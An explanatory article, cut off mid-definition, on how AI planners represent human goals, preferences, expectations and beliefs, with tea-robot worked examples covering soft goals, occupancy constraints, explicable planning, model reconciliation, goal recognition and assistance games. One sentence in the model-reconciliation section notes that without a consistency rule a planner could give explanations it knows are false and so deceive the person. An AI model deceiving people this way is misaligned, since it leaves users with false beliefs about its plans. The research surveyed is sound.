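# Modelling human goals, preferences and expectations inside AI planners

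## How does a planner represent goals, preferences and expectations?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a model of the world and an objective, and searches for actions that should achieve the objective. In the standard set-up, a person supplies the objective and the planner treats it as complete, working only towards what the person wrote down.

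Some planners also model what a person wants, which outcomes they prefer, and what they believe the planner can and will do. They do this because people choose objectives based on their understanding of the machine, which can be wrong. Someone who asks a household robot for tea has assumptions about which leaves it will use, but rarely states them. Planning researchers already had most of the notation needed to describe such a person precisely.

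### Goals, and a cup of tea

Classical planning is the simplest setting: no chance, no hidden information. It describes the world with fluents, facts that are true or false and that actions can change, such as "the water is hot". A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment, so *n* fluents give 2ⁿ possible states. An action has preconditions (fluents that must be true before the planner can use it), a list of fluents that it makes true and a list that it makes false. If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, the next state is

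(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means: take out what the action deletes, then put in what it adds.

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) write a planning problem as ⟨D, I, G⟩. D contains the fluents and actions, I is the starting state, and G, the goal, is a set of fluents that must be true at the end. All other fluents can end up either true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to any state containing all of G. If every action costs 1, the best plan is the shortest.

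Their running example is a robot whose owner asks it for tea. Here is a small version, with some details filled in. The seven fluents are *water hot*, *old leaves in hand*, *good leaves in hand*, *arm extended*, *ladder climbed*, *tea made* and *good tea* (tea made from the good leaves), which makes 128 states. The robot has six actions:

| Action | Must be true first | Makes true | Makes false |
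|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water | nothing | water hot | nothing |
| Take old leaves | nothing | old leaves in hand | nothing |
| Extend arm | nothing | arm extended | nothing |
| Take good leaves | arm extended | good leaves in hand | nothing |
| Brew old leaves | water hot, old leaves in hand | tea made | water hot, old leaves in hand |
| Brew good leaves | water hot, good leaves in hand | tea made, good tea | water hot, good leaves in hand |

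At the start every fluent is false, and the goal is {tea made}. Boiling water gives {water hot}. Taking the old leaves gives {water hot, old leaves in hand}. Brewing them gives {tea made}, which completes a plan of three actions. The plan that ends in good tea needs four, because the robot has to extend its arm to the top shelf. Both plans satisfy the goal, so a planner that correctly minimises plan length will always use the old leaves.

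### Preferences, and what a planner may give up

A sequence of actions is a plan only if it achieves every goal fluent. Preferences rank the sequences that do. *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* (2023) distinguishes hard goals, which are mandatory, from soft goals, which are desires that the planner should take into account. For a building management system, keeping the offices clean might be a soft goal.

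The usual way to make a soft goal precise is to give it a numerical value. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) defines the utility of a plan as the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the total cost of its actions. Suppose the tea drinker makes *good tea* a soft goal worth 4, extending the arm costs 5 because it drains the battery, and every other action costs 1. The plan with old leaves costs 3 and achieves no soft goal, so its utility is −3. The plan with good leaves costs 8 and achieves the soft goal worth 4, so its utility is −4, and the planner chooses the old leaves. If the person valued good tea at more than 5, the extra cost of getting it, the planner would extend the arm.

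Keyder and Geffner also proved that action costs can already express everything that soft goals of this kind can. Their construction gives each soft goal a dummy hard goal, which the planner must reach after the real plan ends, using one of two actions. The "collect" action is free but requires the soft goal to be true. The "forgo" action is available when the soft goal is false, and costs what the soft goal was worth. In the tea example, the old-leaf plan now costs 3 + 4 = 7 and the good-leaf plan 8 + 0 = 8, the same ranking as before. An ordinary cost-minimising planner can therefore handle soft goals. On competition problems, the best such planner solved 78 to optimality, against 71 for the best specialist planner on the original versions. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, had earlier found that handling soft goals directly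 worked better. Keyder and Geffner attribute the disagreement to an uninformative search heuristic in the rival cost-based planner and to a missing optimisation.

In a delivery example from Benton and colleagues, a truck carries three packages and four places need one, with deliveries worth 50, 100, 300 and 100. The best plan skips the delivery worth 50, even though the road there has the lowest cost on the map.

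A planner can penalise a plan for the preferences it violates instead of rewarding it for what it achieves. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) builds this approach into a version of the standard language for writing planning problems. The user names each preference and gives it a penalty. If three preferences have penalties of 10, 5 and 1, a plan that violates the first and third scores 11, and a plan that violates the second and third scores 6. The plan that scores 6 is better because its total penalty is lower.

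PDDL3 can also express preferences about the order of events, which no condition on the final state can capture. For example, someone may like the milk in the cup before the tea, but the cup ends up with both either way. PDDL3's *sometime-before* operator applies to the whole sequence of states. It requires that if tea is in the cup in some state, milk was in the cup in an earlier one. If this condition is written as a preference, the planner can violate it but incurs a penalty. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) describes a current example, a planner for configuration updates that accepts preferences of the form "this update before that one" and makes any plan that breaks one incur a penalty before it can continue.

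All of this assumes that the person can supply the numbers, and that the value of good tea and the battery charge used belong on one scale. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) uses the name "net-benefit planning" only for problems where value and cost share a scale. Where they don't, the problem is "oversubscription planning", which usually sets a cap on total cost. A cap of 10 lets the robot use the good leaves and a cap of 5 does not, and nobody has to say how much battery a better cup is worth. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) gives the soft goals no values at all, because it assumes that people's preferences among them are hard to draw out and do not fit a utility function. This is an assumption, not a finding, but it is believable, since few people could say whether good tea is worth 4 or 6, and in the example the answer decides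 which tea they get.

### Reward, and how often a policy visits a state

Classical planning does not model chance. The standard model for planning with uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability that an action in one state leads to another, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a starting state. A fixed sequence of actions is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, so the planner computes a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

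The planner maximises expected total reward, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35. Discounting makes the planner favour rewards that come sooner and keeps the total finite when the process never stops.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, use a tiny MDP with a starting state and two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. For a numerical example, suppose the left switch is faulty and leads to the safe state with probability 0.8 and to the unsafe state with probability 0.2, while the right switch always leads to the unsafe state. The process stays in whichever end state it reaches. The reward is 1 for each step in the safe state, −1 for each step in the unsafe state and 0 in the starting state, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

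A policy's occupancy frequency for a state is the discounted count of its visits to that state. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

d(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s} ]

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the process is in state *s* at time *t* and 0 otherwise. For the policy "press left", the start has an occupancy of 1, because the process is there once, at time 0. From time 1 onwards it sits in an end state, and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … adds up to 9. The safe state gets four fifths of that, 7.2, and the unsafe state gets 1.8. Multiplying each occupancy by the state's reward gives the policy's total: 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4. Pressing right gives −9.

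The occupancy of a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states, including itself. The safe state's occupancy of 7.2 satisfies this rule, since 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 7.2) = 7.2. Because the rule and the total reward are both linear in the occupancies, finding the best policy becomes a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which fast solvers exist. The planner solves for the occupancy of each pair of state and action, then divides it by the total for that state to get the policy.

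The occupancies above sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Other researchers multiply them by 1 − γ, as *TRAM* (2024) does, so that they sum to 1 and can be read as shares, here 0.1 for the start, 0.72 for safe and 0.18 for unsafe. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe occupancies as lying between 0 and 1, but their linear program's solutions sum to 1/(1 − γ). The factor never changes which policy is best, but it matters when someone sets a limit such as "at most 0.05", which makes sense only for shares.

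Mechergui and Sreedharan use such limits to represent what a person expects. An expectation has three parts: a set of states, a comparison (<, >, ≤, ≥ or =) and a number between 0 and 1. "Never end up unsafe" becomes ⟨{unsafe}, =, 0⟩. "Be safe most of the time" could be ⟨{safe}, ≥, 0.7⟩, and pressing left satisfies this, with a value of 0.72. They claim only that expectations about which states the planner should visit, and how much, can be written this way, not that people think in these numbers. Expectations about order, such as milk before tea, can also take this form if the states record what has already happened.

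The switches example shows how an expectation differs from a reward. Pressing left is the best available policy, but it breaks the expectation of never being unsafe, as would every other policy in the example. A reward function has no separate category for conditions that must hold. It only gives each state a value, so a planner that maximises reward presses left whether the penalty for the unsafe state is 1 or 1,000, with no sign that the expectation can't be met. A planner that checks the expectation directly can report that it has no acceptable policy.

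### Three descriptions that can disagree

The tea request involves the planner's model, the human's model of the planner, and the intended goal, which are easy to confuse with one another.

The planner's model is the starting state and the table of six actions. Suppose the tea drinker has forgotten the old tin at the bottom of the cupboard, remembers only the good leaves on the top shelf, and believes that the robot can climb a ladder to fetch them. The human's model of the planner then has no actions for taking the old leaves or extending an arm. It does have one for climbing the ladder, and taking the good leaves requires *ladder climbed*. In that model every plan for {tea made} ends in good tea, so the person considers "Make me some tea" a complete instruction.

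The intended goal is {tea made, good tea}. If the robot plans for the stated goal in its own model, it ends in {tea made}, which leaves out the good tea. If it simulates the plan the person pictured, *boil water, climb ladder, take good leaves, brew good leaves*, in the human's model, it gets {ladder climbed, tea made, good tea}. This includes climbing the ladder, which the person does not care about and the robot cannot do. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the intended goal contains everything in the stated goal, and that everything in it is true in the end state the person pictures. The robot has to ask the person which of the other fluents they want, and Mechergui and Sreedharan built an algorithm that chooses the questions. Here, the robot can satisfy the intended goal with a four-action plan in which it extends its arm instead of climbing the ladder.

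This set-up assumes that the person and the planner describe the world with the same fluents, and that the planner already has the human's full model. The second assumption is a strong one. The same distinction between the human's model and the planner's also applies to MDPs, where the two models share their states but may differ on what each switch does.

Mechergui and Sreedharan, following earlier work, define value alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI agent pursuing the objective it was given also satisfies its user's true underlying objective. For the tea robot, pursuing {tea made} must also deliver {tea made, good tea}. Researchers do not agree on a definition. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some are about matching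 objective functions, others about fitting social norms to values. They propose a definition much broader than the tea problem, in which alignment is an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that puts abstract values into practice across different contexts, within the cognitive limits of both, while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups.

### Choices as evidence

To get from what a person does to what they want, a planner needs some assumption about how people choose. Perfect rationality is too strong, since a single slip would rule out the truth. The common substitute is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the probability that a person with reward function *r* picks option *c* from a set *C* as

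P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. Suppose the good leaves are worth 1 to the person and the old leaves 0. They choose the good leaves about 73% of the time at β = 1 and over 99% of the time at β = 5.

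The planner applies Bayes' rule to the formula to infer a person's values from their choices. For example, it might start out thinking it equally likely that the person cares about the leaves (values 1 and 0) or is indifferent (values 0 and 0). If the person then picks the good tin, at β = 1 the planner's belief that they care rises from 50% to 59%. Even if someone who cares would always pick the good tin, it would rise only to 67%, because an indifferent person picks that tin half the time. Many other actions can also count as choices. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the planner can infer that they preferred it to stop. Jeon and colleagues treat a reward function that a person writes down as a choice among the reward functions they might have written, and therefore as evidence about the intended one.

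The formula has known weaknesses. It fixes the odds between two options regardless of what else is on offer, and Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that this fails when options are similar. Adding a second, identical tin of old leaves to the shelf lowers the predicted chance that the person picks the good tin from 73% to 58%, though nothing the person cares about has changed. Pitis derives the formula from a set of axioms, but as a rule for how artificial agents should choose, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way. Researchers also tend to hold β fixed, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes, which treats a person's answers as equally reliable on every question.

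The formula has a worse gap for a planner that models people's beliefs. Its noise scatters choices around the values the person really assigns, but the tea drinker's mistake about the ladder is not noise. They would propose the ladder every time because of a false belief, and no setting of β produces that behaviour. Mechergui and Sreedharan deal with this by computing the formula's costs inside the human's model, where the ladder plan works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related point that the formula is not a model of learning, and has to add a separate assumption about how a person's estimates approach the truth.

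## Why did planners begin to model what people expect of them?

The distinction between the planner's model and the human's model of the planner comes from research on robots that work near people, not from alignment research. That research first aimed to keep robots out of people's way. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) cites work from 2006 onwards on "human-aware planning", in which a robot plans around the people who share its workspace. Such a robot has to guess what a person is trying to do (goal recognition), but it can ignore what the person thinks of the robot.

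AI researchers were slow to take up this work. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) attribute part of this reluctance to a fear that involving a person would be cheating, because the person might end up doing the part that required intelligence. Their group at Arizona State University became interested through a project on human-robot teams funded by the US Office of Naval Research.

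Teamwork with people created a new problem for planners, because a plan that makes sense for a robot can baffle a human teammate. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot whose task is to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest option, but a person who doesn't know about the trouble will be baffled. To predict this reaction, the planner needs a model of the person and also the person's model of the planner.

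### Doing what the observer expects

Zhang and colleagues' answer was explicable planning, in which the planner accepts a costlier plan because it is closer to what the observer expects. It picks the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π′)

where π′ is the plan the observer expects, dist measures how far apart the two plans are, and α sets how much extra cost the planner will accept to close the gap. At α = 0 this is ordinary planning.

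A planner that had the human's model could compute π′ by planning with it. Zhang and colleagues treated that model as hidden and instead used people's reactions to learn how far a plan was from π′. A person watches a plan one action at a time and labels each action with the task it seems to serve. An action that seems to serve no task gets no label, and the plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. A statistical model learns to predict the labels, and the planner uses the predictions to guide its search.

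They tested this on a robot building towers from blocks that look identical, though some are heavy and take more effort to lift. The least-effort plan can involve extra moves with light blocks, which look unnecessary to anyone who can't tell the blocks apart. Thirteen people watched videos of eight problems, picked because the least-effort plan was likely to look odd. They could see a purpose in 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the least-effort plans. For comprehensibility, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 and the least-effort plans 6.92. The loss of efficiency seems modest. In a separate simulation of a rover, plans chosen to make the next task easy to predict, which also raised explicability, averaged 24.6 steps against 23.1.

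The robot's abilities limit this method, because the plan a person expects may be very inefficient or impossible for the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore use the human's model to guide planning, but never to replace the planner's own model.

### Changing what the observer expects

The alternative is to keep the best plan and correct the person's understanding of the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues call this model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). Planners could already explain their plans, but only in terms of their own models, which was useful mainly to experts debugging the software.

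One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Someone who doesn't know this sees the tucking as a pointless extra step. Adding one fact to that person's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the robot's plan optimal in that model.

An explanation here is a set of corrections to the human's model, each of which brings it into line with the planner's. The explanation is complete if, in the corrected model M̂,

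cost of the robot's plan in M̂ = cost of the cheapest plan in M̂

A person who sees that the plan would work could still believe that a better one exists, so a complete explanation must also show that none does. To find the smallest such explanation, the planner searches through possible sets of corrections to the human's model, starting with those that make the fewest changes. It works out the best plan under each corrected model and stops when its own plan is just as good.

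All that replanning takes time. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The search also shortens some explanations more than others. With ten differences, the planner had to give only two or three facts in the block-stacking problems and one or two in the rover problems, but in a delivery domain with five differences it had to give four or all five. Chakraborti and colleagues tested only the algorithm. They made the "human" models by deleting random parts of the planner's model, and assumed that the planner knows the human's model and that the person plans as well as the machine does.

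The smallest explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. Suppose Fetch's user later learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. They will now expect a separate crouching action, and the plan will look wrong again. An explanation that gives both facts will still work after any further corrections. There may also be several smallest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently, so a planner can't choose between them just by counting facts.

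Every correction has to agree with the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the planner could generate explanations it has marked as false, and so deceive the person.

### One building, two routes

In their paper on balancing the two methods, Chakraborti and colleagues put both to work in a damaged building. A robot inside has to photograph a certain spot, while a commander outside follows its progress on a map that predates the damage. There are three routes, with costs added here for illustration:

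| Route | On the commander's map | In the building | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual corridor | open, and the shortest way | blocked | impossible |
| Through fallen walls | closed | open | 5 |
| Rubble passage | passable after clearing | passable after clearing | 8 |

The commander expects the robot to take the usual corridor. For explicable planning, suppose the distance between plans is the number of unexpected stretches on a route. The route through the fallen walls has six and the route through the rubble has two. At α = 1, the first route scores 5 + 6 = 11 and the second scores 8 + 2 = 10, so the robot clears the rubble.

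With model reconciliation, the robot goes through the fallen walls and reports that there are two new openings and that the usual corridor is blocked. The robot never enters that corridor, but it reports the blockage because the commander would otherwise still believe that a shorter route was available.

Even the rubble route needs some explaining, since the commander has to hear that the usual corridor is blocked. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Their planner minimises

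number of facts to explain + w × extra cost over the best plan

Going through the fallen walls scores 3, because it involves three facts and no extra cost. Clearing the rubble scores 1 + 3w, so the robot clears the rubble if w is below 2/3 and goes through the walls if w is above 2/3. A low w would suit a robot with a poor radio link, since each message is hard to send.

They also had 27 people play the commander and judge whether the robot's plans were the best available, with bonuses for good scores. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact, and plans that were optimal on the old map had a cost of 16 and needed none. Participants asked for explanations of the compromise plans about as often as for the robot's best plans, even though the explanations were shorter. They asked about a third of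 the time even when the plan was optimal on the map they were shown. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a route, since people are not optimal planners.

### Three asymmetries

A commander with an accurate map can have all the facts and still be unable to tell whether a route is the shortest. *Human-aware AI* (Sreedharan, 2023) uses the example of a robot that pours cold water over a tea bag to distinguish three ways in which a person and a machine can differ.

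The first gap is in knowledge of the task. The user doesn't know that the robot can't handle a kettle safely and will heat the cup in a microwave instead. Model reconciliation deals with this kind of gap.

The second difference is in reasoning ability. Two parties can have the same facts and draw different conclusions, because people's reasoning is limited and machines' reasoning ranges from optimal to poor. Giving a person more facts may not help, but simpler ones might. For example, a robot can describe dipping a tea bag without mentioning its joint angles.

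The third reason is a mismatch in vocabulary. Many systems represent the world in terms that mean nothing to their users, and users may ask for things the systems have no terms for. For example, a robot that can't tell good tea bags from bad ones can't understand a user who asks for the good ones.

Researchers have given these gaps unequal attention. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) reviewed 46 papers published at major AI conferences between 2020 and 2023. The vast majority modelled what people know, a few modelled how people reason, and the fewest modelled people's vocabulary. The search terms included "aware", "modeling" and "theory of mind", so the sample probably overstates how much AI research models people.

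The same review proposes a definition of "human-aware". *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI* (2022) examined an early conference talk and article on the subject and found that the label had been in use for years without a formal definition. Tulli and colleagues set two conditions: the designers must acknowledge that the system will interact with people, and they must consider modelling those people when they design it. Adding a user interface to a finished planner would not qualify. A designer who considers modelling the user and decides against it still meets the second condition. Meeting both conditions does not show that a system works well with people. Tulli and colleagues consider studies with human participants the most reliable way to test that.

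They also say that the model a system needs depends on the person's role. For an end user, the person's own knowledge, abilities and goals matter most. For a supervisor, who gives the machine instructions or feedback, the person's model of the planner matters most. Someone who sets a planner's objective is in the supervisor's position.

### Running the models in reverse

Explanation and explicable planning both take the goal as given, so they can miss wishes that nobody stated. Suppose the robot with the light bulbs breaks them and tells the person that it couldn't easily reach the switch or the blinds. If the goal is only that the room be dark, the plan is now optimal in the person's corrected model, so the explanation is complete by the definition above, even though the bulbs are still broken. People expect a robot to use the switch, so explicable planning would probably have saved the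 bulbs, but only because the expected behaviour happens to respect a wish that nobody stated.

In *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*, a 2022 position paper for a NeurIPS workshop, Sreedharan and Kambhampati argued that most work on value alignment sidelined the human or made unrealistic assumptions about how people interact with machines. They proposed a formulation that generalises the frameworks built for explanation. Sreedharan later described alignment as effectively the inverse of explanation.

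In model reconciliation, the planner starts with its own plan and changes the human's model until the plan looks right in that model. In alignment, the planner starts with what the person said and leaves the human's model as it is, mistakes included. It uses that model to work out what the person thought would happen, then uses its own model to look for a way to bring about the result they wanted. Mechergui and Sreedharan turned this into an algorithm for goals and extended it to reward functions in their work on expectation alignment.

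The planner could try to match either the behaviour the person expected or the outcome. Explicable planning matches behaviour, which is reasonable when the stated goal is complete, because every valid plan then delivers what the person wants, leaving only how it looks to consider. When the goal is incomplete, a robot can match the expected behaviour perfectly and still fail to deliver what the person wants. For example, a tea drinker may believe the good leaves are in the red tin when someone has moved them to the blue one. A robot that matches the expected behaviour takes the red tin and makes bad tea, whereas one that matches the expected outcome works out that the person expected good tea and takes the blue tin.

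People sometimes care how a job gets done, such as whether milk is poured before tea. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat such preferences as part of the outcome and record them in fluents, which works only if someone has included the right fluents in the vocabulary. Relying on the human's model is also riskier in alignment than in explanation. If the planner has that model wrong, an explanation may include a useless fact or omit a necessary one, but in alignment the same error can change the goal the planner pursues.

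The two uses of the models can work together. The robot that takes the blue tin will puzzle anyone watching, but it could clear up the confusion by saying where the leaves are now. Sreedharan sketches a longer exchange in which the robot infers what the user wants, proposes a plan with an explanation, and lets the user revise the objective in response. If the robot finds an opportunity that the user overlooked, it tells the user and pursues the opportunity only if the user's expectations change. Sreedharan describes building systems that can do all of this as an open challenge.

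## How can a planner learn a goal it was never given?

The methods so far start from a request, but a robot that shares a kitchen with someone often doesn't get one. It sees the person open a cupboard and has to work out what they are making before it can help. It can do this by planning in reverse, starting from the actions and looking for the goal that would make them sensible.

### From actions to a goal

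Most early systems for goal recognition compared what they observed with a library of plans that someone had written in advance. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the library with an ordinary classical planner. The observer needs a planning model, a list of candidate goals and a starting probability for each. For every candidate goal G, it computes

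Δ(G) = cost(G, with) − cost(G, without)

where cost(G, with) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in order, and cost(G, without) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. A large Δ means that the observed actions would be a detour for someone pursuing G. The observer converts the difference into a probability,

P(observed actions | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G)))

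and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the starting probabilities. As in noisy rationality, β sets how reliably the person picks cheap plans.

The planner needs no changes. Ramírez and Geffner add a fluent to the planning model that becomes true once all the observed actions have happened in order. They then ask the planner for one plan that ends with this fluent true and another that ends with it false.

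Suppose a blue tin holds the good leaves and a red tin holds the old ones. Making tea from either tin takes three actions: boil the water, take the tin, brew. The pantry has a spare packet of each kind, and fetching one takes two extra actions. The robot sees someone take the red tin.

| Candidate goal | Cheapest plan that takes the red tin | Cheapest plan that does not | Δ | Chance of taking the red tin (β = 1) |
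|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea from old leaves | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Tea from good leaves | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.27 |

If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants old leaves is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. At β = 3 it would be 95%, and at β = 0 it would stay at 50%.

A simpler formula compares the optimal plan that fits the observations with the optimal plan overall. Here the differences would be 0 and 1, and the probability that the goal is old leaves would be only 65%. The simpler formula ignores how much worse a plan that avoided the red tin would be for anyone who wanted the old leaves. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved that the two formulas give the same result except in cases like this one, where every optimal plan for some goal contains the observed actions. For finding routes on a map,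 the simpler formula took less than half the time. They also found a version that ranks a traveller's possible destinations in the same order using only the starting point and current location. With it, an airport security system could ignore a passenger's detours for coffee and a newspaper.

People rarely take the best route to a goal, so a useful method has to allow for inefficient behaviour. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, someone crosses a grid towards one of six places, along a path that is not the shortest route to any of them. Their earlier method accepted a goal only if an optimal plan for it fitted the observations, so it would have rejected all six. Their newer method ranks them instead. After six steps, Δ is about 3.2 for one of the places, A, and 0.8 for another, C. If those were the only candidates, C would have a probability of 88% at β = 1. By the eleventh step, the method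 correctly identifies E as the destination.

Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on six sets of problems. In one, the task was to identify which of three meals someone was preparing from the objects they took and the appliances they used. With 10% of the actions visible, the true goal was among the top-ranked ones in 88% of problems, and with half or more visible it always was. Another set was a puzzle with 20 possible words to spell out in blocks. With half the actions visible, the method always ranked the right word among its top candidates when it used an optimal planner, but took about 24 minutes per problem. With a fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found, it took 53 seconds and was right 54% of the time. The observed actions all came from plans that the researchers had sampled, some of them deliberately inefficient, so these results show how well the method recognises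 the goals of planners, which may behave differently from people.

The method also counts only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, those actions should have a one in four chance, but the formula gives them one in two. The method can also be overconfident when someone behaves erratically or tries to mislead the observer. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) deal with this by measuring how inefficient the behaviour is and lowering the confidence of the estimate to match.

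A planner still needs a list of candidate goals. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) had a vision-language model propose them from one to three demonstrations. Each proposal is a short program describing a task, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright and in size order. A planner then scores each proposal by how rational the demonstration would have been if that were the task, and the model uses the scores to propose better candidates. In new scenes, the system's success rate exceeded that of systems in which a vision-language model planned without this scoring, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three.

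### The same action, a different goal

Ramírez and Geffner assume that the person and the observer both know the starting state. That assumption matters in the tin example. If someone swapped the leaves while the tea drinker was out, the tea drinker may take the red tin because they think it still holds the good leaves.

An observer can allow for this by inferring the person's belief and goal together. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed a model of how people understand each other's actions, in which an observer has a model of how a planner chooses actions and applies Bayes' rule to run it backwards. With beliefs included, the rule is

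P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(actions | goal, belief)

The last term comes from planning in the world as the person believes it to be. In the example, someone who wants good leaves but believes each tin holds the other's leaves has an 88% chance of taking the red tin, the same as someone who wants old leaves and knows which tin holds them.

The robot's conclusion therefore depends on its estimate of the chance of a mistake. If it estimates 10%, the probability that the person wants old leaves is 71%. If it estimates 90% because it saw someone swap the leaves, the probability that the person wants good leaves is 71%. At 50%, the robot learns nothing about the goal from seeing the person take the red tin. It can infer only that the person probably either wants old leaves and knows where they are, or wants good leaves and doesn't know where they are.

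Further actions can resolve the ambiguity. If the tea drinker opens the red tin, looks inside and puts it back, they almost certainly wanted the good leaves. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied inferences like this with animations of a hungry student. The student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look at a parking spot behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Although no Mexican truck appeared, the 16 people who watched this concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly expected a Mexican truck behind the building.

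Baker and colleagues' model can reach this conclusion because it includes what the student can see from each position, how this changes his beliefs, and how he plans given those beliefs. A model that assumes everyone knows the true state of the world cannot reach it. In two experiments, Baker and colleagues' model closely matched people's judgements.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that can also judge statements about beliefs. It follows a player who is searching boxes for a key. The player's belief is a set of possible worlds, each with a weight. When the player finds a box empty, the weight of every world with the key in that box drops to zero. The player is assumed to be noisily rational, which means they are more likely to choose actions with a lower expected cost of reaching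 the goal. If the player goes straight to box 3, the model infers that they thought the key was there. From people's ratings, Ying and colleagues also estimated that "might" requires a probability of at least 0.2, "believes" 0.75 and "must" 0.95. The model's judgements of statements about beliefs correlated highly with people's.

Considering beliefs as well as goals takes much more computation. Ying and colleagues represent a belief by distributing a fixed number of equal units of probability among the possible worlds. With ten worlds and five units, there are 2,002 possible beliefs, and the observer has to consider each one with every candidate goal. Someone also has to decide which beliefs and goals to include. *AutoToM* (2025) aims to automate that step by proposing a model for each question and adjusting it.

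### Helping while still unsure

A robot that learns a person's goal by watching them has to decide when it knows enough to act. Suppose tea from the right leaves is worth 10 to the person and tea from the wrong leaves 2, and the robot thinks both are equally likely to be the right ones. If it brews now, the expected value is 6. If it waits to see which tin they take, it will be right 77% of the time, and the expected value is about 7.6 after subtracting 0.5 for the delay. Asking them gives 9, after subtracting 1 for the interruption. Once the robot is 95% sure, though, brewing straight away is worth 9.6, which is more than it would get by asking.

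People seem to make similar calculations. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had 222 people play a treasure hunt in which they could search for themselves or watch, at a small cost, another player who knew where things were. On one map, people watched for an average of 2.9 steps. When the map had two more places to search, they watched for 7. A model that compared the likely value of watching with its cost predicted people's viewing times about as well as one half of the participants' times predicted the other half's.

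*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) names Alan Fern and colleagues' decision-theoretic model of assistance, first published in 2007, as one of two early sources for the mathematics of assistance. In a hidden-goal model like this, the person has a goal that the assistant cannot see, and acts according to some rule that depends on it. The assistant's problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state, here the goal, is hidden and the planner has to keep a probability for each possibility.

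The other is the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), which researchers now usually call an assistance game. In a hidden-goal model the person's rule is fixed, whereas in an assistance game the person can also choose actions for what they will tell the machine. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write the game as

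⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where

- S is the set of states of the world
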